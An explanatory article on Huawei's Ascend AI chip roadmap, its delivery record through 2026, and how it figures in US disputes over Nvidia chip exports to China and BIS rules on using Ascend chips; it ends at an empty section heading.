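# Huawei's Ascend roadmap as evidence in United States debates over selling Nvidia chips to China

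## The chips, the export rules and the two readings of Huawei's plans

Ascend, a line of artificial intelligence chips designed by the Chinese telecoms and electronics company Huawei, is China's main alternative to chips from the American company Nvidia. On 18 September 2025 Huawei published a three-year roadmap with dates and specifications for four new Ascend chips. The roadmap soon became evidence in an American dispute over whether the US government should let Nvidia sell its chips in China. Supporters of sales cited it as proof that Nvidia has a serious rival there, while opponents cited it as proof that US export controls are holding that rival back.

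### What the chips do and who makes them

An AI model is, in practice, a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, computers run huge amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights slightly after each batch, often for weeks and on thousands of chips at once. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor with many small circuits that do these multiplications in parallel.

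Buyers want high memory bandwidth as well as raw speed. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move from memory to the processor each second. It matters because the weights are stored in memory beside the processor and must reach its circuits before any multiplying can start. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, McGuire explains that training needs both high speed and high bandwidth, while for inference bandwidth often matters more than speed.

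A rough calculation shows why a chip with low calculating speed can still be quite useful for inference. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in a standard design the chip has to read all the weights for each token. A model with 40 billion weights, at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 80 gigabytes. *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* (Becher, 2025) reports that the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia built for China to fit US export limits, can move 4 terabytes a second. It can therefore read the whole model 50 times a second, which gives a single user at most 50 tokens a second. The H200, a full-strength Nvidia chip, moves 4.8 terabytes a second and would give that user at most 60, although it can do more than six times as many calculations as the H20. Operators usually handle many users' requests together, so each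 reading of the weights supports more arithmetic and the H200's extra calculating speed does help.

Few companies can make the fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips mounted right beside the processor. The US government controls its export to China separately.

Nvidia and Huawei both design chips and rely on other companies to make them. Nvidia uses TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker. US rules bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC or other foreign factories, so Huawei depends on factories inside China, mainly those of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC's technology is behind TSMC's. According to McGuire, US and allied limits on the sale of chipmaking machines have kept SMIC at the "7-nanometre" generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a new chip in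 2020, the A100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. These rules cover both finished chips and the machines used to make them, and people in this dispute often say "the controls" without specifying which they mean. The dispute over Nvidia's sales is about the controls on finished chips, but the controls on chipmaking machines have far more effect on how good Huawei's chips can become.

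### How US rules measure a chip

The main yardstick in the rules is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The legal definition is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because each step counts as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Chips calculate faster but less precisely with shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quoted a speed for short numbers.

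Export rules use a chip's "dense" speed, which for the H200 is half the advertised figure. Nvidia's datasheet (2023) lists 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with the footnote "With sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, provided that the zeros fall in a suitable pattern, and it doubles the advertised speed. Qualcomm (2025), another American chip designer, traces the term "dense" to the dense matrix, a grid in which most or all of the entries are non-zero. The H200's dense 16-bit speed is therefore 989.5 trillion operations a second, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit figures give the same result, since half the listed speed of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. Using the advertised 16-bit speed by mistake would give nearly 31,700, which would wrongly put the H200 far over the legal limit.

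Four chips come up again and again in the dispute.

| Chip | What it is | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia chip weakened for China | Less than a sixth of the H200's | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| B30A | Proposed China version of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's | Higher than the H200's | About 4.0 terabytes a second |
| H200 | Full-strength Nvidia chip of the Hopper generation | About 15,800 | 4.8 terabytes a second |
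| Ascend 910C | Huawei's best chip when it published the roadmap | About 80% of the H200's, or roughly 12,700 | Lower than the H200's |

The H20's bandwidth figure comes from Becher, and the H200's numbers follow from Nvidia's published specifications. The other figures are based on comparisons by McGuire, who, for example, puts the H200's bandwidth 20% above the B30A's.

On these numbers the 910C has nearly five times the processing power of the H20 and is behind the H200, but not hopelessly. This helps explain why American officials could call Huawei a competitor before any roadmap existed. But TPP is a theoretical peak that doesn't reflect how reliable a chip is, how well its software works or how well thousands of the chips run together. McGuire also cautions that such comparisons use the makers' advertised performance, not tests. And a chip's quality matters little if its maker can produce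 only a few. The usual measure for a company or country is aggregate compute, which is the performance of each chip multiplied by the number of chips.

### US decisions from April 2025 to November 2026

The controls on finished chips date from October 2022, when the Biden administration stopped sales to China of chips as capable as the A100 or better. It widened the rules a year later. The decisions at issue here all came under President Trump:

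- April 2025: the administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20, which stopped its sale to China. Becher describes the step simply as a ban.
- July 2025: the administration reversed course and said it would approve licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. In August the two companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.
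- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. As a legal briefing on JD Supra notes, the government was to receive a 25% fee in exchange. Trump declined to allow the B30A.
- 15 January 2026: BIS turned the H200 announcement into a regulation, whose terms follow below.
- 31 May 2026: guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, an obligation that also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.
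- 19 November 2026: a new rule on remote access came into force. It addressed a gap in the older controls, under which Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad that were full of American chips.

The November rule adds two main licence requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, though American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final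 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), computing power is "significant" if its aggregate TPP is above 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards.

### The terms of the January 2026 rule

Before January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips like the H200 to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for some chips. Even if an exporter meets every condition for this review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies can still deny the application.

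To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is well below both limits, and the rule lists it as an example alongside AMD's MI325X. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which prevents companies from designing new chips to fall just under the limits.

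Several conditions protect American buyers. The exporter has to certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and that it will not divert factory capacity needed for American customers, including capacity at foreign factories. The total TPP of a given chip sent to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of the same chip that American customers have received since it first went on sale, which means at most one chip for China for every two in the United States. Past American sales count, so the allowance did not start from zero, but it grows only as long as Americans keep buying that model.

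Other conditions concern the Chinese customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them. It must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own clients. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and must verify that nobody will pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without authorisation from BIS. An American company would find it hard to check these things inside a Chinese data centre. The rule relies heavily on information that buyers give exporters and exporters pass to BIS, although BIS promises to confirm the relevant details routinely.

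Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the deal, must test every shipment on American soil to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It may test a sample from each batch.

The testing requirement also lets the government tax H200s bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but they have to enter the United States first because the new policy covers only exports from there, and shipments to China from a third country still face the presumption of denial. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that a tariff increase with the same performance thresholds accompanied the rule. The fee that Trump announced in December thus became an import duty, which Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes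 as a 25% tariff on eligible chips entering the country on their way to China.

### Catching up or held back

Hardly anyone in this dispute claims that Huawei's chips match Nvidia's best, and according to McGuire, Huawei acknowledges that they do not. The participants disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking and how American sales would affect it.

On one reading, Huawei is catching up. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and their money and engineering effort will improve its next chips, so under a ban Nvidia loses the market and China gets its chips anyway. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the H20 reversal by arguing that sales of less than the best American chips could "deprive Huawei of having this giant market share" (quoted in Becher). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they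 can build" so that Chinese customers would keep buying American chips. The argument depends on Huawei being able to replace Nvidia in China. If Huawei cannot make enough decent chips, a ban achieves its purpose of leaving Chinese AI companies short of computing power.

The other reading is that Huawei is stuck and the controls should stay. McGuire argues that Huawei can neither build chips to rival Nvidia's nor make enough weaker ones to compensate, and concludes that Huawei "is evidence that the controls are working." McGuire attributes Huawei's difficulties mainly to the limits on chipmaking machines, which would remain in force even if Nvidia sold H200s to every company in China. Those difficulties alone therefore don't justify restricting sales of finished chips. McGuire also argues, however, that because Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, each imported H200 adds computing power that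 China would otherwise lack. Even if Huawei is held back, keeping Nvidia out may still give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have won.

Both readings predate the roadmap. When the Commerce Department issued guidance on the use of Ascend chips in May 2025, and when the administration reversed itself on the H20 that July, the evidence about Huawei came from its existing chips, the 910B and 910C, and from the CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 910Cs into one machine. Sacks and Lutnick made their remarks that summer. The roadmap became part of the debate only after 18 September 2025, and it mattered most in the dispute over the H200, starting in the weeks around Trump's announcement that December.

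## What Huawei announced in September 2025 and what it has delivered

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the roadmap on 18 September 2025 at the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Huawei published an English text of his speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), which is the best record of what the company promised. Besides the four chips, Xu announced several very large machines that would use them.

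### The four chips

Xu promised a new generation every year, each with double the computing power of the last. The table gives speeds in quadrillions of operations per second, on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

| Chip | Planned launch | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Largest single machine planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | First quarter of 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB a second | None named |
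| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB a second | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 8,192 chips |
| Ascend 960 | Fourth quarter of 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB a second | Atlas 960 SuperPoD, 15,488 chips |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB a second | None named |

The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but different memory. Huawei intends the 950PR for "prefill", the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process all the words together, so this stage needs a lot of calculation and relatively little memory traffic. The 950DT is for training and "decode", the stage in which the model writes its answer and memory bandwidth matters most. A 950PR could read the 40-billion-weight model in the earlier example from memory 20 times a second. A 950DT could read it 50 times a second, the same as Nvidia's H20.

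Xu said that the 950PR would use a cheap type of Huawei's own HBM, called HiBL 1.0, and that the 950DT would use a faster type, called HiZQ 2.0. If so, Huawei would no longer depend on export-controlled foreign memory. Xu did not say who would manufacture Huawei's HBM.

The speech gives exact memory figures only for the 950DT. The figures for the other chips come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, a market research firm's summary of the event, and some of them conflict with the speech. Xu said the 960 would have twice the memory bandwidth of the 950 chips, or at most 8 terabytes a second, but Forrester lists 9.6. Forrester's figure of 288 gigabytes of memory for the 960 does match the speech. Xu said the Atlas 960 SuperPoD would have 4,460 terabytes of memory, which is 288 gigabytes for each of its 15,488 chips. Xu also said that every new chip would have more memory than its predecessor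 and double the bandwidth. By Forrester's figures, the 970 does not have more memory than the 960 or double its bandwidth. The 950PR does not meet Xu's description either. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, it has the same 128 gigabytes as the older 910C and half its bandwidth.

By the measure in US export rules, total processing performance (TPP), the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds both give a TPP of 8,000, against roughly 12,700 for the 910C. Xu gave no 16-bit speed for the 950, but it would raise the chip's TPP only if it were more than half the 8-bit speed. The 950 improves on the 910C in other ways, including support for 8-bit and 4-bit formats and 2.5 times the bandwidth for exchanging data with other chips. The 960 would have a TPP of about 16,000 and the 970 about 32,000, so most of the promised improvement was at least two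 years away when Xu spoke.

Epoch AI offers a likely reason for the step down. The 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres and will depend much more on SMIC. A larger piece is more likely to contain a manufacturing defect, so Huawei gets more working chips from SMIC's less mature production lines by keeping the pieces small.

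### Linking many weaker chips

Xu conceded that Huawei's individual chips are behind. In the speech, Xu repeated a point from the year before, that mainland China will trail in chip manufacturing technology "for a relatively long time". Later Xu said Huawei had decided to concentrate on combining chips because it does not have "access to advanced process nodes", meaning the newest generations of that technology. Caixin's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025) covers a group interview the same day, in which Xu described clusters of lower-performance chips as the way to reach similar computing power. According to TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, Xu added that overseas companies might build better single chips but could not build a "supernode" like Huawei's.

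A supernode, which Huawei also calls a SuperPoD, is a group of chips with connections so fast that software can treat them as one computer. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange results before any of them can continue. In an ordinary cluster, the eight or so chips in one server exchange data quickly, but the network between servers is slower, so chips spend part of their time waiting. Huawei says this waiting takes up more than 40% of training time in clusters of 100,000 chips, according to the company announcement in Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). The announcement also cites a simulation by one of Huawei's own laboratories, in which supernodes of about 4,000 chips increased the utilization of such a cluster's computing power 2.75-fold.

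Huawei had to solve a cabling problem to extend the fast connections across a whole hall. Xu said copper cables are reliable but can join two cabinets at most, while optical cables reach much further but fail more often. Huawei's solution combines redesigned optical parts with a communication protocol called UnifiedBus, which detects a fault on an optical path within about 100 nanoseconds and switches to another path. Xu claimed a range of more than 200 metres and a delay of 2.1 microseconds.

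Each Atlas 950 SuperPoD would consist of 160 cabinets and occupy 1,000 square metres. Sixty-four of them would form an Atlas 950 SuperCluster of more than 520,000 chips, due in the fourth quarter of 2026. An Atlas 960 SuperCluster of more than a million chips would follow a year later.

Xu compared the Atlas 950 SuperPoD with the NVL144, a system Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026, and said that Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times as much computing power. By Huawei's own figures, then, each Nvidia processor would do about 8.5 times as much work as each Ascend. Huawei's machine would also fill a hall, while Nvidia's would fit in a rack. The comparison is fair evidence that Huawei can design bigger machines, but it gives a buyer little information about the cost or electricity needed for a given amount of computing.

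According to Epoch AI, all 384 chips in the CloudMatrix 384 can communicate at full speed at the same time, but the 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD cannot. Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a SuperPoD, so data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. The bandwidth Huawei quotes is what each chip can send into the network, and does not guarantee how much arrives. Good software can keep the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, and the design suits some models well, especially those that consist of many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token. But Epoch AI notes that Huawei does not publish the network measurements needed to judge the design.

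### What Xu left out

In the speech, Xu did not name a factory or process node for any of the four chips. He also gave no yield (the share of chips that work when they come off the production line), production target, price or figure for power consumption. The speech therefore does not show how many Ascends China will have or what they will cost to run.

Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the 950 and will make the 960 on its N+3 process, and that the 970 will probably move to N+4, which fits only about 20% more transistors into the same area. Huawei promises that the 970 will be four times as fast as the 950. Most of that gain would therefore have to come from putting more silicon into each package, in larger pieces, more pieces or both. Larger pieces have more defects, and a complicated package can fail during assembly, which wastes all the good parts inside it. Huawei could therefore meet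 its speed targets and still have few chips to sell.

### Why Huawei might publish a plan

Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) points out that Huawei had long kept quiet about its chip business. Xu explained the sudden openness in part by saying that customers and partners had raised many requests about Ascend, and that the chip roadmap was a topic of "common, if not the greatest, interest" to them. This makes commercial sense, because a company that rewrites its software for Ascend chips commits to them for several years and will want to know that better ones are coming. Nvidia had already told customers what it planned for 2026 and 2027.

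Xu did not mention a political motive, so any account of one is inference. The speech came a day after Beijing barred Chinese companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor. Zhang (2025) quotes an expert who called the announcement "well timed" given the government's growing emphasis on self-reliance. Buyers who had just lost access to those Nvidia chips would have welcomed a schedule for domestic ones, and officials could cite it in support of their policy. But Huawei also held its conference in September the following year, so the date alone is weak evidence of coordination.

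American policymakers are a less likely audience for the roadmap. Americans might see a strong roadmap as evidence that export controls had failed, which would help the case for lifting them. Huawei would gain from looser limits on chipmaking machines, but more Nvidia sales in China would hurt it, and showing progress could just as easily provoke tighter limits. Xu mentioned the American restrictions only in passing, as "reasons we all know".

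### The 950 chips so far

Huawei appears to have met its first deadline. Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned.

However, Epoch AI thinks the 950PR's memory, though labelled HBM, is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type common in phones and laptops. It cites a purported photograph of the chip in which the memory modules sit too far from the processor for HBM. Supply also supports this view, because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing plenty of LPDDR in early 2026 and very little HBM. Such memory would be consistent with the roadmap, which always gave the 950PR a low bandwidth. The evidence suggests that Huawei kept to its schedule by designing the first chip to avoid HBM, which it could not get in quantity.

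The 950DT is the harder test, since it needs real HBM. Its deadline, the fourth quarter of 2026, runs until the end of December. Evidence that Huawei was selling the chip built up during the year:

- In June Huawei's cloud division was promoting it, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei Cloud targets Agentic AI race with Ascend 950DT*.
- In early September AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relayed a report that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 of them for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, despite concerns about performance and delivery times.
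- A few days later China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with the chip.

The reported orders and price quotations do not show that Huawei has delivered the chips, and they are hard to reconcile. The reported value of DeepSeek's order, $2.56 billion, works out at $16,000 a chip, less than half the price in the Reuters report. Huawei announced on 17 September that "950 supernodes" were in commercial use at scale, but these may not contain any 950DTs, because Xu had said in 2025 that the 950PR would also go into SuperPoD servers. Early buyers may also get less memory than the roadmap promised. Epoch AI notes that Huawei lists both 96-gigabyte and 144-gigabyte versions of the 950DT, and assumes that the chips shipping in 2026 have 96 gigabytes.

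In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a working Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the planned maximum (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Its stated speed was also an eighth of the planned figure, so the stated speed per chip had not changed. Huawei may still deliver the full version by the end of 2026.

Much less is known about whether the chips perform as specified than about when they arrived. Common comparisons do not settle the question, including one in the Macau Daily Times, where analysts call the 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. Epoch AI also works from published specifications, and says there is too little evidence from production workloads to assume that Huawei's large systems make up for its weaker chips. It expects real performance to fall further short of Nvidia's than the specifications imply, because Huawei's software is less mature and leaves more of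 each chip idle. DeepSeek earlier failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

Xu promised in 2025 that Huawei would publish most of the code of CANN, the software layer through which programmers use Ascend chips, by the end of that year. In September 2026, Huawei reported that CANN was running as a regular open-source project and that 61% of its developers came from outside the company (Caijing). CANN had 5,270 monthly active developers, a small community compared with Nvidia's, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

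### The revised roadmap of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, a year after Xu's speech, David Wang, another of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced that the 960 was ahead of schedule. Like the 950, it would now come in two versions. The 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter early. The 970 was still due in 2028, and Wang added another chip, the 980, for 2029.

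Both claims of an early arrival count from the fourth quarter of 2027, the date given in the 2025 keynote. Slides that Huawei (2026) presented in April still showed a single 960 in a fourth quarter. Huawei therefore did not create the gain by changing the original date. The wording did change slightly. Xu had said when the 960 would be "available", while the Chinese announcement in Caijing gives the dates when the two chips will be "ready" (就绪), which could mean that the design is finished some time before customers can buy the chip in quantity.

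The new plan is more modest for complete systems than for chips. According to 董, the air-cooled version of the new 960 supernode will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled version in the fourth, so buyers will get complete systems at most one quarter earlier than originally planned. The supernode is also much smaller than the one in the original plan. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) gives it 4,096 chips and 8 quintillion operations a second at 8 bits, against 15,488 chips and 30 quintillion in the 2025 plan. That is still about 2 quadrillion per chip, the speed Xu had promised. Memory is about 250 gigabytes per chip instead of 288, although the total of one petabyte may be a round number. Huawei still aims to link up to a million chips, now by joining many of these smaller supernodes.

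Huawei released the 950PR before the 950DT, which left it most of a year to find HBM for the DT. It plans to release the 960DT before the 960PR, only one quarter after the deadline for the 950DT. If the 960DT also needs the faster memory, Huawei will have to find HBM for both DT chips at nearly the same time.

Wang's strongest evidence of deliveries concerned an older chip, the 910C. According to Wang, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with it, up from just over 300 a year earlier. (The summary at the top of Dong's article lists these as 950 systems, but Huawei's own text in Caijing identifies them as 910C systems.) AsiaOne puts the number of customers at more than 370, compared with the 20 or so Xu mentioned in 2025. Wang named none of them, gave no breakdown and did not say how many chips each supernode contained. A full supernode has 384, so 1,000 would hold 384,000 chips,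 but smaller versions would lower the total. The growth is still substantial, and it suggests that Chinese customers will buy large Ascend systems when Huawei can supply them.

*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) described the September event as including "a candid admission that supply cannot keep up". *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), which relays an article in *The Register*, reports that Xu conceded later that month that Huawei's chips are less powerful than imported ones and that the company cannot make enough even for China. Xu argued that the chips were still worth buying because no foreign government can cut off the supply. For now, Huawei is prioritizing Chinese customers over those abroad.

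Market conditions fit the admission. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that buyers could no longer get even the older 910C. Huawei's quoted price for the 950DT had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, which the sources in China Economic Review attributed to the cost of HBM. By November Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM, according to a report in *The Information* summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 promise of in-house memory. Huawei may well have designed the memory itself, but someone still has to manufacture enough of it.

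### What a roadmap can prove

The roadmap is good evidence of what Huawei intends to build and the performance its engineers are aiming for. The company's record since the announcement gives some reason to take the dates seriously, since the 950PR arrived on time and the 960 was moved up. But the schedule only commits Huawei to having each design ready by a certain quarter. Huawei could meet it by making a few thousand chips or a million, however much of their speed its software uses.

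Xu said the Atlas 950 SuperCluster would go on the market in the fourth quarter of 2026. Each one needs 524,288 of the 950DT chips, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 320,000 of them in all of 2026, too few for a single SuperCluster.

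## The Commerce Department's guidance on using Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, four months before Huawei published the roadmap, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies around the world against using Ascend chips. Its three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) explains how BIS would apply an existing rule to advanced chips from Chinese companies. GP10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance, transport or service an item while knowing that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it, or is about to. A buyer can therefore be liable for handling an item after someone else's offence, much as under a law against handling stolen goods.

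### How a Chinese chip comes under American law

BIS needed a reason why an American agency could regulate a chip that a Chinese company had designed and sold, perhaps to a customer in a third country. Its reasoning has five steps:

1. US export rules cover some goods made entirely abroad. Under the "foreign direct product" rule, they apply to an advanced chip if its designers used certain American software or technology, or if the factory used machines that derive from such technology. BIS thinks that one or both are likely for every advanced chip from a designer with headquarters in China.
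2. Making such a chip probably required at least two licences. The designer has to send its design files to the factory, and the factory has to send the finished chips back to the designer or seller. BIS says each of these transfers probably needed a licence, even if both companies are in China.
3. Huawei's legal status adds a further requirement. Huawei has been on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations subject to special licensing, since 2019. For Huawei and some other listed companies, the restrictions extend to many foreign-made products, so their involvement in developing or producing a chip can itself require a licence.
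4. If nobody obtained these licences, the design or production of the chip likely broke US rules. BIS presumes that this is what happened.
5. GP10 then applies to the chip wherever it goes. Anyone who knows of the violation and still buys or uses the chip commits a violation of their own.

GP10 requires "knowledge". Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) that this term in the export rules includes awareness of a high probability. BIS says twice in the guidance that there is a "high probability" that an advanced Chinese chip needed a licence. Lichtenbaum argues that by publishing this, BIS effectively gave the whole industry that knowledge.

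BIS had used the same method against Russia. GP10 used to come up mainly when a company discovered it had exported something illegally and had to stop dealing with the item. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in violation of US controls. Any company that serviced a listed aircraft could no longer claim it didn't know about the violation.

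BIS's case against Ascend chips is less specific than its case against the aircraft, for which it listed individual planes that had made particular flights. For the chips, it infers a violation from how Chinese companies generally design and make them, and it published no evidence about the production of any one Ascend model. The inference is reasonable for Huawei, which has relied on SMIC and, reportedly, on chips that TSMC made for it.

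### The chips and activities covered

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. The 910D does not appear in the roadmap that Huawei published that September. BIS says it will update the list as needed and that GP10 can apply to chips that are not on it. In general, GP10 covers chips that meet the parameters of category 3A090 in the US control list and come from a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or from a subsidiary of such a company. For data-centre chips, the main threshold in 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, slightly below that of Nvidia's A100.

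Violators risk fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges could be the most serious penalty for a foreign company, since it can cut the company off from American goods.

A buyer can try to overcome the presumption by getting its supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the transfer of the chips back. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warns that this will be difficult in practice. The usual licensing exceptions do not help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

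The one exception is that BIS will not take action against someone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do, for example by taking it apart. This protects the laboratories that examine Huawei's chips and produce findings used elsewhere in the debate. But the exception refers to the capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit, or chip), so a company could not safely rely on it to test a rack of Ascends on its ordinary work.

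The guidance's scope is unclear. According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials have told industry groups that most activities connected with these chips could raise a GP10 problem, including supplying a part that another company will build into an Ascend server and updating software that supports the use of an Ascend chip. Lichtenbaum doubts the legal basis for this, since a company that sells a part for a server is arguably neither using nor servicing the chip inside it. He suggests that BIS put its interpretation and reasoning in an official document.

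### The press release and its rewording

Much of the early coverage followed a BIS press release that was blunter than the guidance. BIS said in the release that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported the same day. The guidance says only that using them "risks violating" the controls.

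BIS soon changed the release. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), another law firm's summary, noted an updated version on 16 May. The current text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is still dated 13 May but now refers to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

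The new wording is more accurate, because a user breaks GP10 only if there was an earlier violation and the user knew of it. But it changed little legally. The guidance is still addressed to companies "in the United States and abroad", and the presumption and penalties are the same. Three days after the update, Crowell & Moring told clients that the guidance amounted to a prohibition on using, selling, financing or servicing the three named chips, by Americans or foreigners. The text does not impose a formal worldwide ban, but a cautious company would probably act as if it did.

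### China's response and the Malaysian announcement

China objected at once. The warning came only days after trade talks in Geneva had produced a temporary truce, and The Japan Times reported that Beijing accused the Trump administration of undermining those talks. China did not abandon the truce, and it lifted its retaliatory measures as promised, according to the Associated Press' *China Blasts New U.S. Rule Banning Use of Huawei's Ascend* (2025). On 19 May a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that the rewording had not changed the substance of the warning, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported.

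Two days later the ministry threatened companies that followed the guidance, saying that anyone who "implements or assists in the implementation" of the American measures may be violating China's anti-foreign sanctions law. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* notes that this law gives Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions.

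The two warnings conflict for a company with business in both countries. It can quietly choose Nvidia chips for commercial reasons without offending either government. But Lichtenbaum advises American suppliers to find out whether their customers use advanced Chinese chips and to ask them to confirm that they comply with US rules. A supplier that asks a Chinese customer this in writing could create evidence for a case against itself in China.

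The dispute reached Malaysia the same week. On 19 May, Teo Nie Ching, the deputy communications minister, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026. David Sacks promptly cited the plan as a sign that Chinese AI technology was already competing abroad. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Teo's office had retracted the remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

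The timing suggests that the American warning had an effect, but nobody can be sure without an explanation from the ministry. The episode is even weaker evidence of Huawei's reach. If the 3,000 units were single chips, they would have filled fewer than eight CloudMatrix 384 systems, and the government disowned the announcement before anyone had shown that a contract existed.

### Could a data centre abroad use the Ascend 950?

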